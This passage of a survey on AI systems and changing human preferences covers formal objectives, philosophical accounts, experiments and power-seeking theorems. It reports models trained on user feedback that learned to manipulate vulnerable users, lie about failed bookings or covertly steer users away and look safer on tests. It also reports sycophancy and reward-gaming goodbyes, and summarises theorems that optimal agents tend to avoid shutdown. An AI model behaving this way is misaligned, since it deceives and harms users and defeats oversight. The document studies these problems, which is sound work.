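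Finally, the model counts only preference states that the person could reach under some policy, so it leaves out unreachable ideals. Some philosophers would judge a life by what the person would want if they were fully informed and impartial, but if no policy can bring anyone to that state, the corresponding reward function does not affect whether a model is ambiguous. Including it would add another evaluation for a policy to satisfy, and somebody would have to decide which ideals count.

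The restriction also makes the list of evaluations depend on what the system can do. If the system in Bob's story could not show him conspiracy content, the conspiracy theorist would be unreachable, so only the original view would remain and the model would be unambiguous. If the system can show him that content, the conspiracy theorist's view counts even if the system never does so, and however unlikely the change is, because the definition requires only a probability above zero.

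## Which of a person's changing preferences to serve

Even a designer who knows every preference state a person could reach, and how the person would rate every outcome from each state, still has to decide which ratings the AI system should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

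### Eight objectives and two test cases

Let rₜ(θ) be the rating that a person in preference state θ gives to step t. The person's actual state at step t is θₜ, which starts at θ₀ and ends at θ_H. P_noop(θₜ = θ) is the probability that the person would be in state θ at step t if the system did nothing. A "self" is the person in a particular preference state.

One test case is Bob, who opposes conspiracy content until the system shows it to him. The other is Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would dislike living as a poet once he did.

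The table shows what the best policy does under each objective, for Bob over three or more steps:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | E[Σ rₜ(θₜ)] | Shows the content | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | E[Σ rₜ(θ_H)] | Shows the content | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | E[Σ rₜ(θ₀)] | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
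| Natural-shifts reward | E[Σₜ Σ_θ P_noop(θₜ = θ) rₜ(θ)] | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | E[Σ rₜ(θₜ)], using only policies that leave the evolution of θ as it would be under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | E[rₜ(θₜ)], one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | E[Σ rₜ(θ*)], for one chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
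| ParetoUD | No single total; every self must do at least as well as under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward rates each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This protects Derek, who would give low ratings throughout his life as a poet, but it fails Bob, whose original self gives one bad rating before his new self gives any number of good ones.

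The case for final reward is that people are often better judges of their lives in hindsight. But the system can influence the preferences they use to judge. Even over a single step, showing Bob the content earns 100, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when he rates it, while doing nothing earns 10. With Derek, the best policy keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him. His old ambition returns before the final rating, so he approves of a career he disliked at the time.

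A myopic system can still shape the person who rates it, even though it ignores later ratings. Clickbait is one example, because it is rewarded within one step. Derek's case is another, because the first push towards poetry pleases his ambitious self and the system takes no account of the misery that follows.

Privileged reward suits a designer who is confident that one preference state is the right one to judge by. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is an idealised version based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The formula doesn't specify how to choose the preference state θ*, and a good choice for one person may be a bad one for another. For example, if the designer treats the ambitious Derek as the real one, the system will make him a poet, and he will be miserable.

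Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect both men without someone choosing a θ* for each, and both do so by having the system do nothing. Even in Derek's case, the verdict is a judgement. Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should leave him alone, but they acknowledge that readers may disagree with their verdicts, and someone who values achievement above contentment might favour his ambition.

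### How serving initial preferences goes wrong

Initial reward counts only the preferences a person had at the start. Carroll and colleagues show two flaws in the reasoning that this is a simple safeguard because the system should gain nothing by changing later preferences.

A system that keeps using a person's original ratings may stop that person from changing. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he loses interest by chance, it will try to revive his interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term for the danger that advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society. Retraining the system on new feedback may not help, because the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist and he will ask for more of the same.

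Lock-in can also mean keeping someone away from an experience. In *Overcooked*, suppose a human who cares only about delivering plates wanders into a far corner of the kitchen. On the way back, the human could easily put an onion in a pot, which would help the team's score. But that one onion would move θ from 0 to ½, making the human more interested in onions. A robot that serves the original preference therefore has a reason to stop the human from picking up the onion.

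Second, the system may push people away from the preferences it serves. Derek's ambitious self wants him to be a poet, but living as a poet makes him dislike it. In the model, he then rates each step at −10. If his ambitious self would rate each step at +10, the system scores 50 over five steps of poetry, while Derek's own ratings add up to −50. Carroll and colleagues point out that the loss by his own ratings can be arbitrarily large.

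Their example of Charlie makes the same point with drinking water. Charlie drinks one unit a day and wants to drink two, so he rates his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the assistant can get him to drink two only by making him worry enough about dehydration to aim for three. Drinking two units is then worth 0 by his original standard, the best possible result, but −5 by his new, more anxious one.

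Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which is also the idea behind the random-recommender baseline. A child's tastes can then mature, and the system will serve the mature ones. But this doesn't help Derek, who would never become a poet without the assistant. His preferences without it would remain ambitious, so the system would still push him.

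Constrained real-time reward has the system maximise people's ratings as they give them, but forbids any policy that makes preferences evolve differently from how they would if the system did nothing. This rules out even welcome influence, so it defeats the purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which people may use because they want to change.

### Changes that every self accepts

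ParetoUD permits influence if no self would be worse off for it. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total of the ratings that self θ gives to policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Inaction always passes, because it equals itself. ParetoUD therefore adds Pareto efficiency, which rejects a policy if another policy that passes is better for at least one self and worse for none.

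Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to choose either career, and Taylor will then come to prefer it. The following ratings are made up to fit their description:

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while undecided | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
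| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

All three of Taylor's selves prefer becoming a cook or a teacher to staying stuck, so persuading Taylor to take up either career is unambiguously desirable, and inaction fails the efficiency test. Constrained real-time reward would have left Taylor stuck, because it rules out persuasion that changes Taylor's preferences.

The rule never compares one self's ratings with another's. Multiplying a row of the table by 1,000 does not change the result, so a self cannot win just by giving higher ratings, the way the conspiracy theorist does under real-time reward. But without such comparisons the rule cannot choose between the two careers, so the system has to break the tie arbitrarily, even though its choice determines who Taylor becomes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future work could use voting rules or similar methods to share the gains fairly between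 selves.

In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. His original self rates three steps of inaction at 30. Showing him the content even once would lower the total to −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, so his original self vetoes it. Diana has the same ratings as Bob, so her AI personal trainer may never nudge her to exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when the rule permits only inaction, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

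Every self the system could create gets a veto, however undesirable that self is. If the system could also persuade Taylor that staying stuck was best, the resulting self would veto both careers. A more persuasive system could therefore have fewer permitted ways to help.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, so the rule would often recommend it in practice. Inaction does always satisfy unambiguous desirability, but Pareto efficiency rules it out in Taylor's case. Their practical concern is still reasonable, because a real person has many reachable selves and an objection from any one of them is enough to rule out an action.

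### How closely training methods match the objectives

Carroll and colleagues also match existing training methods to the objectives. Training recommenders by reinforcement learning resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Learning what a user wants once and then training a chatbot on long simulated conversations resembles initial reward. Farquhar and colleagues' forecast from a trusted policy and the penalty on preference shifts are both close to natural-shifts reward. Most deployed recommenders are myopic. Carroll and colleagues proposed constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD themselves.

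The matches are loose, and some depend on what counts as a time step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a language model's answers, and training makes the model produce more answers like the ones they prefer. If each word fragment is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after all of it has had a chance to sway them. If each turn of a conversation is a step, it resembles myopic reward, because training considers only the next reply.

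The matches also depend on much the same assumptions as learning a DR-MDP from records of people, including that the system can infer each person's preference state from what it observes. If these assumptions fail, the system learns a blend of many people's preferences at many moments. Carroll and colleagues treat such a blend as a privileged reward whose θ* may not match any one person's preferences.

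The raters who compare answers are also often not the users. Training then gives the system an incentive to influence the raters, and any effect on users is indirect. Carroll and colleagues say that technical precision is not their main aim here. Kanwal and Tran summarise several of the matches without these conditions, so the matches seem firmer than they are.

### What philosophers say about changing selves

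Carroll and colleagues relate the eight objectives to earlier philosophical answers about how people should make decisions when their preferences may change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses a present-aim theory, under which people should act on their present aims and give no special weight to future ones. Under the rival self-interest theory, they should aim for whatever is best in the long run, even when they now want something else.

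Carroll and colleagues find the present-aim theory close to initial reward, perhaps with a system that replans at every step. Such a system would push Derek into poetry, let him quit when he came to dislike it, and push him into it again when his ambition returned. They find no clear counterpart to the self-interest theory, because it is unclear whose ratings determine what is "best in the long run". Parfit also rejected the idea that people can in practice judge their lives from outside time, since they make every evaluation at a particular time.

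Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), as Carroll and colleagues read it, proposes asking how each person one could become would evaluate the world they would be in. This test counts against Derek taking up poetry, because as a poet he dislikes his life. For Bob it favours conspiracy theories, because he rates his world at 100 per step as a conspiracy theorist and at 10 otherwise. Carroll and colleagues object that the test relies on the judgement of future selves, which is doubtful when undue influence may have produced those selves.

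In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew instead takes a weighted average. A person's local utilities express what they value at one time, and their global utility, which should guide decisions, gives some weight to the local utilities they have at other times. Suppose Bob's original view gets weight w and his changed view gets 1 − w. Each step of inaction is then worth 10w − 100(1 − w), and each step of conspiracy content is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). Inaction is better if w is above about 0.65, however far ahead the system plans.

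The weights remove the effect of the planning horizon, but the ratings must still be on a common scale. If the conspiracy theorist's ratings were a hundredth as large, any w above about 0.02 would protect Bob. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant step forward but raise two difficulties. People who reconsider the weights at each decision may make inconsistent plans. Also, Bob's rating of −100 may already reflect how little he thinks a future conspiracy theorist's happiness should count, so it is unclear how to separate the weights from the ratings.

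Averaging over selves resembles averaging over different people, and some researchers treat the problems together. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes change over time as an extension of other alignment problems. In one framework it covers, Klassen and colleagues judge how satisfied each party is over a whole course of events. The comparison between selves and people is limited because a system that serves Bob can create one of the selves whose wishes it then counts, whereas a system that combines several people's wishes usually takes those people as given.

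The philosophical work closest to ParetoUD concerns nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices. Paul and Sunstein (2019) hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2022) replied that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing the preferences people use to judge it, and suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues say that unambiguous desirability generalises Pettigrew's test to policies with many steps.

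### Judging how a preference changed

Every self can approve of a change that leaves the person worse off by his own ratings. In Charlie's case, ParetoUD permits the assistant to make him anxious about dehydration because all his selves would rather he drank two units than one. Each self compares the two amounts with its own level of anxiety held fixed, so the harm of becoming more anxious cancels out. Yet the ratings Charlie gives at the time fall from −1 a day to −5.

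An alternative is to judge the change itself. Ashton and Franklin would do this by asking people about their meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences), but those can change too. Carroll and colleagues describe a reply by the economist David George, who argued in 2001 that most changes affect only first-order preferences. George held that even when meta-preferences change, one can still assess people's welfare as long as the two kinds don't change in tandem. His argument covers someone who starts to enjoy junk food while still wishing they didn't, but not someone whom a persuader makes both enjoy it and feel glad that they do.

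In the 2023 essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, a change's legitimacy depends on how it came about, regardless of the values that result.

Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed after a recommender shows him a stream of jazz videos. All three end up with the same taste, but Daniel directed the process and could have stopped at any time, while the cult took most of that control away from Elsa. Finley's case is unclear because nobody coerced him, but he didn't seek the change and the platform may have weakened his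 ability to reconsider it.

The test can rule out a change that someone wants but couldn't stop halfway, such as a treatment programme that doesn't let them leave early. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will rule out some good changes, including pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful.

Ammann's concern that a system may prevent legitimate preference change extends the idea of reward lock-in, because a system can do this without steering anyone's preferences. Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications by fixed criteria. A human reader might notice an unusual strength in an application and realise that the company ought to value it. The AI passes over that application, so the company never learns what its criteria left out.

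Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and does not give a formula for legitimacy. A utility function U(ξ) over a whole history could in principle express self-determination, since U can depend on how each change happened. Someone would still have to specify which facts show that a person was in control, and a DR-MDP that records only Finley's preferences and the videos he saw may not contain those facts.

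*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, provides a rubric for real conversations. The rubric does not count a change of values as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically theirs. It also accepts changes that follow naturally from correcting a factual mistake. A reviewer can look for these signs, but the person who feels that the new view is authentic has already changed, and a skilful manipulator could produce the same feeling.

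### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran turn several of these ideas into constraints on an AI system. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, the system tries to improve R*(τ), a person's true well-being over a whole history τ. Nobody can observe R*, so the system has to estimate it. The system may use only policies that satisfy five conditions, which they call meta-preferences.

Inner coherence concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as practical goals and deeper commitments. Someone may work longer hours to support their family and find that the extra work harms their family life. If D_coh measures how much the layers disagree at a given step, the condition is

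Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

where sₜ is the person's situation and beliefs, γ discounts later conflict and ε is the most conflict the designer will allow. Reflective endorsement, the limit on how dissatisfied the person may be at the end, has the same weakness as final reward. Bob would satisfy it as a contented conspiracy theorist.

Bounded influence limits how far a policy π may move preferences away from their course under a baseline policy π₀:

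Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here d measures distance. The sum of Δ(t) over time must stay within a budget B, and each Δ(t) must stay below a maximum. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. If a recommender has an equal chance of making a moderate user strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing, the average stays moderate and Δ(t) is zero. The definition of influence in a DR-MDP compares whole probability distributions, so it would detect this change.

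Epistemic integrity forbids the system from acting in ways expected to make any factual belief that shapes the person's preferences less accurate. To apply this condition, the model represents beliefs separately from preferences. The condition could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which have identical ratings and dynamics in a DR-MDP, because conspiracy content makes Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. It helps little in Derek's case, because he wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy and so need not hold any false belief.

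Kanwal and Tran describe the fifth condition, empowerment under uncertainty, only in words. The less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should protect that person's ability to shape their own future.

The framework therefore has a state, a rule for how it changes and four conditions, all stated mathematically. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction, distance and factual error, and how strict each limit should be. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for ways to capture how values change through growth, reflection and deliberation, but Kanwal and Tran criticise it as largely descriptive. Their framework is more precise about where such ideas would enter a model, but nobody could train a system on it without first making the choices they leave open.

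The choice of baseline can determine whether a system passes. Kanwal and Tran say that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing course involves addiction or discrimination, and that educational software might need to be compared with a human tutor. If a program changed a pupil's interests as much as a good tutor would, it could pass when compared with the tutor but fail when compared with no intervention.

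## Evidence from trained language models and real users

Models of changeable preferences assume that systems trained on people's responses learn to exploit them, and that people's preferences shift when they use such systems. Researchers have tested the first assumption mainly by training language models, and the second in experiments on thousands of real users.

### Training on simulated approval

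Companies can train a language model on its users' reactions, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, as well as on the judgements of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such reactions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
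|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rewards encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives higher ratings later if they try it and enjoy it | Leave out the drawbacks |
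| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only examples of good and bad replies. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the replies that drew their most positive and most negative reactions became the examples. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and rarely misbehaved, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Larger models in the Gemma-2 family learned it too.

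At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-talk simulations so that most users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users still rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits, it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged those users' habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This model scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

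Two attempted fixes were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a separate language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in booking assistance the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

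These results show a model exploiting the way people give feedback, which is a broader category than user tampering. In three of the four settings, the model doesn't need to change what the user wants. For example, the user in therapy talk already wants encouragement, and the traveller doesn't know that the booking failed. Only in action advice can a reply change the person and thereby affect a later rating, and Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, which would give slower influence time to raise ratings, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than one or two steps did.

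### Training on real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, and the company released it although some expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

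Several things changed at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In a Dynamic Reward MDP, that change corresponds to a longer horizon, which can remove some incentives to influence users and create others.

Meta ran a more controlled test, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which chatbot replies users would mark with a heart, then used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. They compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, though the rate rose only from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies.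 Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The chatbot became more cheerful and also began to say goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the chatbot had learned to exploit this comparatively harmless habit. A version that gave hearts a third as much weight received 9.7% more hearts without repetitive goodbyes. The test counted reactions, so it can't show whether users' preferences changed.

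Competition for an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. One model then produced more harmful content on every measure, and the other did so on all but one. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of comparisons, so some of what the models learned from simulated customers carried over to humans.

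Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically when training makes a model more agreeable. In an idealised version of training, the new probability of a reply y to a prompt x is proportional to

π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where π_base is the original model, r is the learned reward and β is the strength of training. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest, and the reward for agreeing is one point higher. The trained model then agrees 40% of the time when β is 1, and 65% when β is 2. If corrections earned more, training would make agreement rarer. Training thus amplifies a bias in the reward, which can come from raters who favour agreement.

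The formula applies to each prompt separately, which helps explain why Williams and colleagues' model treated a small minority of users differently. If encouragement gets a higher reward only when the prompt describes a particular kind of user, training makes it more common for those users and doesn't change the other replies. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement, calculated to keep sycophancy from rising above the original model's level while changing the trained model as little as possible.

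### What feeds change in their users

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active US users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The main sample contained 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved attitudes to policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 41% of those who switched expressed a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who kept the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility between parties did not change detectably.

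In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, study co-author Philine Widmer calls these effects small by the usual conventions but notes that they appeared after only seven weeks. The researchers did not survey people again, so they could not measure how long the new attitudes lasted.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, as in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts they still see after returning to a chronological feed. Among users whose algorithm was switched on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't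 observe.

If the explanation is right, switching a recommender off is a poor way to measure how much it has already influenced people. Kalra's experiment with random feeds in India has the same limitation. A designer who used either result as a baseline could wrongly conclude that a feed has little influence, when its influence has persisted after the feed was removed.

The X experiment changed people's stated attitudes and which accounts they follow, but neither is necessarily a change in what they want. In a Dynamic Reward MDP, the list of followed accounts is part of the external state s, so someone can keep seeing conservative posts from those accounts even if their preference state θ has not changed.

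Behaviour can also change without any measured change in opinion. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders in a copy of Reddit's popular feed. Posts lower down received about 40% less engagement, but their position did not affect how relevant, trustworthy or good people thought they were. A recommender that inferred preferences from clicks alone could mistake the effect of position for a difference in taste.

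### What conversations change

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or free choice. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues:

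| Assigned topic | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| All 981 participants | 25.4% | 31.9% |

Over the same month, the share of all participants who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The researchers measured this stated preference only up to day 28, and they did not check whom people actually turned to. The study enrolled 2,539 people but excluded many for missing tasks or surveys, so the final sample was also selective. The differences between the three groups are still good evidence that the topic mattered, because the researchers assigned topics at random.

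People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards, even after the researchers accounted for their initial choices. However, people who were already growing fonder of AI may have shared more feelings for it to validate. In Han and colleagues' test, training on users' heart reactions made the chatbot's tone warmer, and these reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Training on user reactions might therefore favour replies that draw people towards AI, but neither study tested whether such training makes people more likely to choose it.

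Experiments on persuasion followed people for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed politics with a language model, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their stated attitudes remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) recontacted 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after they had talked with an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 at the follow-up. In a separate study, the AI had persuaded people to give more money to charity than professional canvassers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

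Those were mostly short conversations. A chatbot that someone uses every day can renew its influence before it fades, so a single conversation is a poor guide to the effect of years of use. The evidence on deeper values is weak. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found changes in moral judgements that were still present about two weeks later, but it had only 53 participants.

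### A changed preference or a changed belief

Someone who starts confiding in an AI model may want something different than before, or may have learned that the model is more supportive than they expected. Suppose a person values a conversation with it at p × w, where p is how likely they think it is to be supportive and w is how much they value support from it. If p is 0.5 and w is 10, the conversation is worth 5 to them. Raising p to 0.8 makes it worth 8, and so does raising w to 16. If choices depend only on this value, a designer who watches the person choose between that conversation and other activities can't tell which number changed, no matter how many choices they observe.

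One way to tell a changed belief from a changed preference is to offer an outcome the person is certain about. For someone who knew the model would be supportive, the conversation would be worth 10 if their belief had changed and 16 if their preference had. Another way is to ask about beliefs directly, as Shi and colleagues did in two laboratory experiments. They randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI model or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI would choose AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human.

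Participants' beliefs about AI also changed. Those who had originally wanted a human came to rate the AI's support as highly as those who had wanted the AI had rated it beforehand. Beliefs about emotional support had been the strongest predictor of choice before the conversations, so the change in choices may reflect what people learned about AI, without any change in what they want from a conversation.

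People might also choose AI more often because talking to friends has become harder work, even if their opinion of AI hasn't improved. The title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests such a change in how people experience human interaction. The paper's longest experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,400 US adults.

Because Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly enough to include beliefs, they don't need to separate these explanations to predict choices. But the separation matters when a designer has to respond to a shift. If people want a product because they have false beliefs about it, the designer can correct those beliefs. A system that treats the same choices as evidence of a preference will keep offering the product. Penalizing every change in θ could also discourage a chatbot from correcting a user's mistaken belief,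 since θ includes beliefs.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show what a remedy for false beliefs can look like. Their model treats a shopper's preferences as fixed and lets a chatbot influence only what the shopper expects. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings given immediately after a conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Language models supplied the ratings for both. The researchers then tested the two assistants on 200 people:

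| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Buyers liked both assistants equally at first. A difference appeared when they learned whether the product had the feature they needed, such as an 8K screen, and decided whether to keep or return it.

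Rating in hindsight works because the outcome can prove a belief wrong. It protects much less against a changed preference, because it then resembles the final-reward objective, under which Bob approves of the conspiracy content.

Liang and colleagues could also be confident that the assistant had changed participants' beliefs and not their preferences, because they had told participants what to look for. Outside an experiment, a buyer might return a television either because they were misled about the screen or because they no longer want a television.

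## POWER and its extension to several agents

A recommender that changes its users' tastes has power over them in the ordinary sense, but formal measures of power are usually based on how much an agent could achieve from its present position, whatever it wants. The best-known is POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined it for a single agent in a Markov decision process (MDP) in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Others then extended it to agents that affect one another, which is necessary for measuring control over a person.

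### Average success over many goals

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a prisoner has little power because most goals are hard to pursue from a cell. In an MDP, a reward function R represents a goal, and the optimal value V*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent with that goal can expect from state s. POWER averages this value over reward functions drawn from a distribution D:

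POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, where γ is the discount factor, converts the discounted total into a reward per step. For example, an agent that earns r at every later step collects a discounted total of γr/(1 − γ), which the multiplication turns back into r.

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of k states and then stay there forever. D gives each state an independent reward, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent goes to the best one. The probability that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so the average of the highest reward is

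1 − ∫₀¹ xᵏ dx = k/(k + 1)

An agent in a permanent shutdown state has one lasting outcome and a POWER of 1/2. Two lasting outcomes give 2/3, three give 3/4 and ten give about 0.91. Each additional outcome raises POWER by less than the one before, and an eleventh adds less than 0.01.

POWER depends on how long each outcome can last as well as on how many outcomes the agent can reach. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, which it must leave after one step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). For a very short-sighted agent (γ near 0), this is close to 2/3, the value it would have if the agent could stay in either state indefinitely. For a very patient agent (γ near 1), it is close to 7/12, because the agent can be in the neighbouring state at most half the time.

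The definition assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would lead their reader to choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. Their appendix therefore defines a version of POWER by the policies an agent would actually follow. In one example, an environment has five lasting outcomes, two of which require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With the same evenly spread rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that can find only the three easy outcomes has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6.

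### What the theorems establish

POWER depends heavily on D. If D contains only a reward function that rewards being in the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results that hold for most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states.

Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms, and the room on the right offers a copy of everything in the room on the left, and something more. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes going right better. This swap pairs each reward function that favours the left with a different one that favours the right, so among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favour the right as the left. A similar argument shows that the position with more options has more POWER under most rearrangements.

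Another theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. Given any one state where the agent could stay forever, the best policy ends up elsewhere for most rearrangements of the rewards, provided there are enough other such states. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state of this kind, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the simple case with k lasting outcomes, shutdown is the best of them with probability 1/k.

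An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In an environment from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that counting rearrangements ignores the fact that designers choose a reward function on purpose. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as much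 the same, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. If it would distinguish between them, designers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Either way, the number of options depends on how finely the modeller divides the world.

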